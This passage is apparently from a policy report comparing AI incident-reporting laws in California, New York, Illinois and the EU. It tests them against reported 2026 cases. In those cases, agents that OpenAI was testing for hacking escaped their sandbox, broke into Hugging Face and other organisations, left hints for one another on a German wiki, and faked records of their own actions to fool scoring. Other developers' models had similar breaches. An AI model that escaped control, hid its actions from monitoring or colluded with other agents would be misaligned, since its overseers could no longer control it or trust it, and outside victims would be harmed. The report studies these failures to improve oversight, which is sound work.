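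Trade associations objected to using revenue at all, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small companies can build powerful models. The computing threshold has a similar weakness, because better training methods may produce dangerous models with fewer operations. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

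### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

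There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

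Some invented events show where the threshold lies.

| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No | Theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| A model acting alone carries out a cyberattack that causes $900 million in damage | Probably not | The damage is below $1 billion |
| A model copies itself to outside computers, and its developer can't stop it | Not unless it also deceived the developer | Loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury |
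| While writing code for its developer, a model disables the monitoring and conceals this | Yes, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The fourth kind requires no harm |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | No | The law excludes such tests |

An earlier version of the bill was broader. According to the committee's analysis, one of the changes made to satisfy opponents limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. A press release on the California State Senate website had described reportable incidents as including major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model, without mentioning that anyone had to be hurt. Under the final text, California may not learn of the near misses that precede a disaster.

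The fourth kind is an important exception, but a developer can report deception only if it detects it. The developer must also judge whether the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, a phrase the law doesn't define.

It makes sense to exclude deliberate tests. If every test that found deception led to a report, the developer that tested most would look the most dangerous, as cautious companies did in California's disengagement counts. The exclusion is also fairly narrow, since deception can still count if a model deceives its developer during training or in a test of its coding ability.

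### Deadlines and what a report contains

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The shorter deadline applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents. The committee's analysis gives the example of a developer detecting that its model helped someone make a biological weapon. But if nobody has used the weapon, no harm has occurred, and the event doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident. This law may therefore not require the developer to call the police, though a responsible developer presumably would.

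The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, attach records or describe how it will prevent another incident. It may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. Cruise's reports to NHTSA also gave a short account of a crash, and they left out the most important fact, that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

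### Risks from internal use

Developers often use their most advanced models themselves before releasing them. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing.

These summaries cover some of the dangers that the incident definition misses, since a developer could describe how a model might escape its control before any escape happens. But they are the developer's own forecasts, and the law sets no standard method for assessing the risk, so two developers with identical models could send very different summaries.

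Trade associations called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators made them confidential and told the state to limit access to staff with a specific need to see them.

### What the state must do with a report

The reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers and members of the public can submit them confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

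The law's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, requires little else. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Neither has to investigate the incident or warn other developers. A warning could therefore reach the state but not another developer whose model has the same fault, just as United's warning never reached TWA's pilots in 1974.

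Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

There are so few frontier developers that a useful description of an incident could easily identify the company. Denmark rejected anonymous aviation reports for a similar reason. If Cal OES publishes only totals, readers won't know what went wrong. A total of zero would be even harder to interpret, as with any register that stays empty. *Trust but Verify* says California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information by urgency. It also urges the state to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

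### Penalties and checks on truthfulness

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. That is less than one day's revenue for any company large enough to face the fine. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

SB 53 does not impose a fine for the incident itself or create new liability for harm that AI causes, so in principle developers have more reason to report than to stay silent. But the attorney general can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and a report might provide the evidence. The reporting section has no safe harbour like the one that protects Danish pilots, and a developer could worry about lawsuits under other laws.

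Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Officials can't enforce this rule unless they learn that a statement was false. The reporting section doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand a developer's records, and legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

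Employees are therefore the most likely source of corrections. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Late amendments removed contractors from this protection, so it excludes outside testers, who may know about a problem and have less reason than employees to stay loyal.

### Who supported SB 53

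Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of SB 53 supporters, which also included AI safety groups, trade unions and consumer organisations. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. In its letter, it argued that the bill would legally require practices that leading developers already followed, and that without such requirements competition might push developers to disclose less.

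Some manufacturers supported a federal nutrition label for a similar reason, since a common rule protects careful companies from less careful rivals. The argument also shows that the law would change little for Anthropic, which already publishes the documents it requires. Anthropic's support therefore isn't strong evidence that it would accept audits or a lower reporting threshold.

The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, two business groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators made further changes. They argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days and that a $1 million penalty was too much for a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and they wanted the law to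 exempt developers from responsibility for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

The first objection is weak, because a developer can file what it knows and amend the report later. The last one is stronger, because the original developer may have no way of knowing what a model did once another company has modified it and is running it on its own computers.

### New York's RAISE Act

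New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before California passed SB 53. The act's original text required developers to report more kinds of event. National Law Review lists theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls, and unauthorised use of a model. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

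Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Just over a week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order meant to take control of AI regulation away from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the New York law while calling for a federal one. Hochul described the two states' laws as a "unified benchmark" that makes up for federal inaction, as reported in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

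New York's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amendment, replaces the original list of events with California's four kinds of incident. New York therefore gave up a broader threshold that would have captured more near misses. The bill also reduces the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

It kept a much shorter deadline. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that is still investigating has more room to argue that it hasn't yet discovered one.

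New York also partly addressed the objection about modified models. Under Hochul's approval memo, a developer may explain the limits of what it knows when reporting on a model that someone else has modified (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

New York's stated use for the reports is slightly weaker than California's. The amendment's findings say the reports should help the government "monitor effectively", while California's wording also mentions assessing and responding. But New York assigns the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and large developers must pay the office's running costs. The office must consider sending reports to the attorney general. Starting in January 2028, it must also produce a yearly report that includes any changes it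 recommends to the law.

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets the new office write implementing rules, which could require further information after an incident, so New York can fill some of the gaps in the reports without another vote. The law's checks on truthfulness are much like California's. It bans misleading statements but does not require an independent audit.

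### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed a similar law but that many of them were captive to special interests, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

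Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The duty to report incidents starts when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until a year later. From then on, they must have an audit every year and let the auditor see unredacted documents. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

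The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law and, like New York's, requires developers to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Sending each report to two offices makes it harder to overlook, but developers may be more guarded because the attorney general can sue.

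The audits may not cover the incident reports. The auditor has to check compliance with section 10 of the act, which deals with safety frameworks and risk assessments, while the duty to report incidents is in section 15. An auditor would still examine whether the developer follows its own procedures for identifying incidents, and might find an unreported one. The act also allows developers to comply through an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires audits of incident reporting, so legislators seem to have thought that their own audits covered incident reports.

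Incident reports are confidential in Illinois, as in the other two states. Illinois must produce its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2029. The only uses the act specifies for the reports are official review, possible referral to other authorities, and recommendations for changing the law.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company that offers such a model in the EU must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

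A serious incident can involve a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An incident can qualify without evidence that more than 50 people could have died, and its link to the model can be indirect.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

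| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies that signed the code must update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports have to explain the cause of the incident and include any related patterns, such as data on near misses. A near miss doesn't require a report by itself, but the AI Office can learn about earlier ones from the reports on a serious incident.

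OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these deadlines. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The act still requires Meta to report serious incidents, but Meta has not agreed to these deadlines.

The AI Office has a clearer way to use the reports than any of the three states. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying misleading information in response to a request. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026.

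### The four laws compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four kinds | Same four kinds | Serious incidents, including a single death |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| If lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
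| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Do near misses count? | Only some deception of the developer | Same | Same | Not alone, but the code covers security breaches |
| Does internal testing count? | Not tests designed to provoke deception; large developers summarise risks from internal use | Same | Same | Under the code, companies send test results in separate reports on each model |
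| What the recipient must do | Review reports and summarise them yearly | Same, and consider telling the attorney general | Review reports and summarise them yearly | No fixed response, but the Commission can investigate and order changes |
| What becomes public | Anonymised totals, from 2027 | Anonymised totals, from 2028 | Anonymised totals, by 2029 | No duty to publish incident reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

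As of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. California's longer deadline will matter less from January, because a developer operating in all three states will have to write a report within 72 hours. But the three states will receive reports of the same few kinds of event, so reporting to all of them does little to reveal near misses.

The federal government remains a threat to the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes it as actively opposing states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. All three states allow developers to meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that is at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, but California's law doesn't, so California could lose the information it passed SB 53 to collect if it accepted a federal standard.

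## How the AI incidents of 2026 became known

In July 2026, just over six months after SB 53 took effect, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state. The public learned of it first from the victim and then from OpenAI. Over the next few months, similar cases came to light at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

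### The incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters and was running the test in an isolated environment that should have had no internet access. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how to cheat on the test.

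Other OpenAI cases became known later. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to leave results and hints for one another. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

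Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April ("Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Models from Meta and Google also entered other companies' systems during testing, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*.

### Who found out, and when

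The table uses a dash where the accounts cited give no answer.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Authorities told | Public | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier signs | European Commission, by 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Victim, then developer |
| German website | 11 May–2 July | – | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September | Outside researchers and press |
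| Australian Medicare | 18 June | – | Australian government, 10 September | – | – |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | – | European Commission, by 30 July | 30 July | Developer |
| Meta | – | – | – | By 9 September | Developer |
| Google | – | – | – | By November | – |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. It told the police and published what it knew on 16 July, but did not yet know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. If the victim had been a small business with no security team, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done.

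The column for when the developer knew is the least informative, yet the deadlines in the AI laws depend on that date. In the Medicare case, the delay from 18 June to 10 September was 84 days. None of the laws in the previous section requires a report to Australia, but their deadlines are a useful standard. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day deadline if it discovered the access on or after 26 August, the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach if on or after 5 September, and New York's 72-hour deadline if on or after 7 September. The 84-day delay could therefore have met all of these deadlines or missed them badly, depending on when OpenAI discovered the access.

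Slow detection may have caused much of the delay. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and it was still searching about 50 petabytes of old training and test data for more cases. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that the search used about 7,000 processors, cost over $500,000 a day and could last for months. Two days of searching cost as much as California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

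A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company no reason to search for incidents. An AI developer that never examined its old records could still comply, as could a carmaker whose cars have no data connection. OpenAI did search, and its long list of incidents now makes it look worse than a rival that hasn't searched.

### When OpenAI discovered the problem

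Even with a complete record of events, people can disagree about when a company discovered an incident. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to a separate OpenAI technical report, staff traced it to agents in a hacking test but decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had taken over an internal service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the tests two days later.

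OpenAI says the leaders handling the July problem did not know how significant the agents' communication was. If so, different employees had each seen part of the problem and nobody had put the parts together. The table shows when a report would have been due for each possible date of discovery if the law had covered the event.

| Possible date of discovery | Due under a 15-day rule | Due under a 72-hour rule |
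|---|---|---|
| 26 May: team sees unauthorised messages and internet access | 10 June | 29 May |
| 27 June: monitoring alert | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: staff find the internal service compromised | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. If the reporting deadline had run from any of the three earlier dates, a 72-hour rule would have produced a warning before the break-in. A 15-day rule would have done so only if the deadline had run from the first date. A warning might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI had the information itself and carried on testing. But if an official had asked why agents had internet access in May, someone at OpenAI would at least have had to find an answer.

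### Why California said the attack was not reportable

On 10 August, a California State Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, Cal OES, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported his testimony.

Three of the law's four kinds of incident (theft of a model's weights, a catastrophe and loss of control) clearly did not apply, because each requires harm that the attack did not cause. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents for days, but nobody was hurt.

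That left deception, which counts even if it causes no harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the three conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal commentary from July, and find each uncertain.

The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Two weeks after Snow testified, outside investigators reported that agents had looked for ways to alter records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records examined contained faked entries. These were small experiments, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scoring rather than a person. But the scoring system belonged to OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue that fooling it meant deceiving the developer.

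The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets this exclusion as covering the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether its agents would deceive it or attack a real company. Their narrower interpretation fits the wording better, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior".

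Finally, the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet. Agents that can hack by themselves are more dangerous than agents that can't, but almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible harm somewhat. This attack was also a long way from killing 50 people. But OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which a regulator could quote as evidence that the risk had risen.

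Snow's conclusion was therefore defensible, although the evidence against it grew stronger after he spoke. Arnold and Llerena also object that, under the law's definition, a developer must determine whether a model deceived it or how much the risk has risen before it files a report. Finding out may take a long investigation, and the report is what would prompt officials to start asking questions.

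In this case, California would have learned very little from a duty to report after 20 July. The report would have been due on 4 August and needed only a short, plain statement of what happened, and OpenAI had already published a longer account on 21 July. A lower reporting threshold would have been more useful for the warnings in May and June and for the incidents that were not yet public.

### The emergency office's defence

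A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern about over-reporting is reasonable, because companies face ordinary hacking attempts all the time and a small office could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. If OpenAI had to report separately on each of the 100 or more organisations it has notified, its reports alone could leave Cal OES with a backlog like the Danish aviation regulator's.

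OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. A reporting threshold could exclude routine attacks on AI companies and still include attacks by their models.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that, when legislators passed the law, none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for reporting an incident. Outsiders can't yet determine whether companies are complying, because the reports are confidential and the state's first summary is not due until 2027.

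In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their controls, KQED warned that silence from Google, Meta and others did not mean they had no such incidents. Later news about Meta and Google confirmed this.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress and had an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake. However, the bill's yearly audits might have uncovered the May warnings whether or not they met a reporting threshold. Newsom's office replied that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for strengthening SB 53.

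### What OpenAI told European officials

OpenAI told the European Commission about the attack directly. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before they became public.

The EU's lower threshold probably explains part of the difference. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents. The EU code's five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, was 25 July, so OpenAI met it if a private briefing counts as a report.

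OpenAI has been less consistent since. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report after the German case, but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't check whether it was late. In the RubyGems case, the Commission said that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The EU's reporting threshold is therefore uncertain, as California's is, though much lower.

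The AI Office can at least request more information. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents, so the companies may challenge the office's authority.

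### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let in outside investigators, though no law required it to. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

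The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They read records from about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, which they believe captured over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board during the attack.

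| Within the investigation | Outside it |
|---|---|
| 26 June to 13 July | The warnings in May, and the agents' takeover of OpenAI systems after 13 July |
| What the agents did and how they reasoned | How training had produced this behaviour |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Whether it was part of a wider pattern |
| Whether agents hid their actions | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies were adequate |

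The investigators could not run their own tests on the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators found several errors in its analysis and expect they missed others.

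OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the final report. The investigators added a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing. They acknowledge that while drafting they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh that risk.

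The arrangement still produced evidence the public would not otherwise have had, including the faked records that bear on SB 53's definition. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data when they said the first set was incomplete. Their findings on the agents are therefore fairly reliable. But the investigators reported almost nothing about the company, and the public knows about the missed warnings only from OpenAI's own account. The investigators did not check that account or see it before publication.

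Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but their report hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise did examine who at the company knew what and when, but by then Cruise had lost its permits and badly needed to regain regulators' trust.

### The Midas Project's complaints

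The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own published safety framework, which SB 53 forbids.

In February the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, without the extra safeguards its framework called for against models that deceive people or sabotage safety work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not do. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. Calvin said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

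The September complaint is easier to check. In May OpenAI published a new framework that promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, the dispute is over whether it had promised to publish them.

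If the state agreed that OpenAI had broken the law three times, the maximum fine would be $3 million. In February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The Midas Project could make these complaints because the promises and the safety reports are public, unlike incident reports. But a company can reduce its exposure by promising less, since SB 53 lets each developer write most of its own rules.

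### Official inquiries

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. By 1 October he had subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of a wider inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state therefore used its general investigative powers to seek details that its AI law had not required OpenAI to report.

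Other authorities are investigating too. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes a request for information by the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, and an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for key records, but Mission Local reported in September that they had received little.

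In November Bonta sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law, but no claim that it failed to report an incident. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and that it had been open about its efforts to fix the problem.

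OpenAI had itself described many of those signs in its August reports. Courts have not yet decided whether it is liable, and the public has an interest in holding a careless company responsible even if it discloses what happened. But other developers will notice that OpenAI searched its records, published what it found and then faced a lawsuit over the same events. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. SB 53 offers developers no safe harbour, and it did not clearly require them to report most of this year's incidents.

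## Proposals for AI safety reporting, tested against the earlier cases

The incidents of 2026 exposed two problems that any change to the AI reporting laws has to address. Developers can stay silent about dangerous events, and those that report them may suffer for it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the fullest account of the choices. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They derived seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. The last column applies these dimensions to California's SB 53.

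| Dimension | Options | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, other outsiders or governments | Developers and the public, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, and theft of model weights |
| How far the danger developed | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or harm | Mostly harm |
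| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Follow-up | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, a yearly summary and possible referral |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, people will report fewer mistakes to a regulator that fines them for those mistakes. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems. They chose industries with well-established reporting, so their sample mostly leaves out designs that failed early. They also did not estimate whether the benefits of reporting for AI would exceed the costs.

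*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations in response to the summer's incidents. The right-hand column gives an example of each problem from those incidents.

| GovAI's recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May |
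| Include training, testing and internal use | The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Outside investigators needed OpenAI's permission |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI had to search about 50 petabytes of old data |
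| Try out safe harbours | California sued OpenAI after it disclosed its incidents |
| Make developers plan fixes, check them and share lessons | OpenAI restarted its tests four days before the attack |

The recommendations have wide support within a small circle of researchers. For example, Kevin Wei, who wrote the 2025 paper with Lennart Heim, began it at GovAI and also helped write *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law.

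### The bills before Congress

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House of Representatives on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Gladewater Mirror carried his announcement in *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would give developers seven days after discovering dangerous activity to report it, and they could add details later. In the most serious cases, the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours.

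A month later, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the broader *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but counts theft of model weights or loss of control even if it causes no injury.

| | SB 53 | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those the Commerce Department designates | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
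| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No report | Report | Report |
| Agent escapes, nobody hurt | Usually no report | Report if it tried to evade human oversight | Report if this counts as loss of control |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

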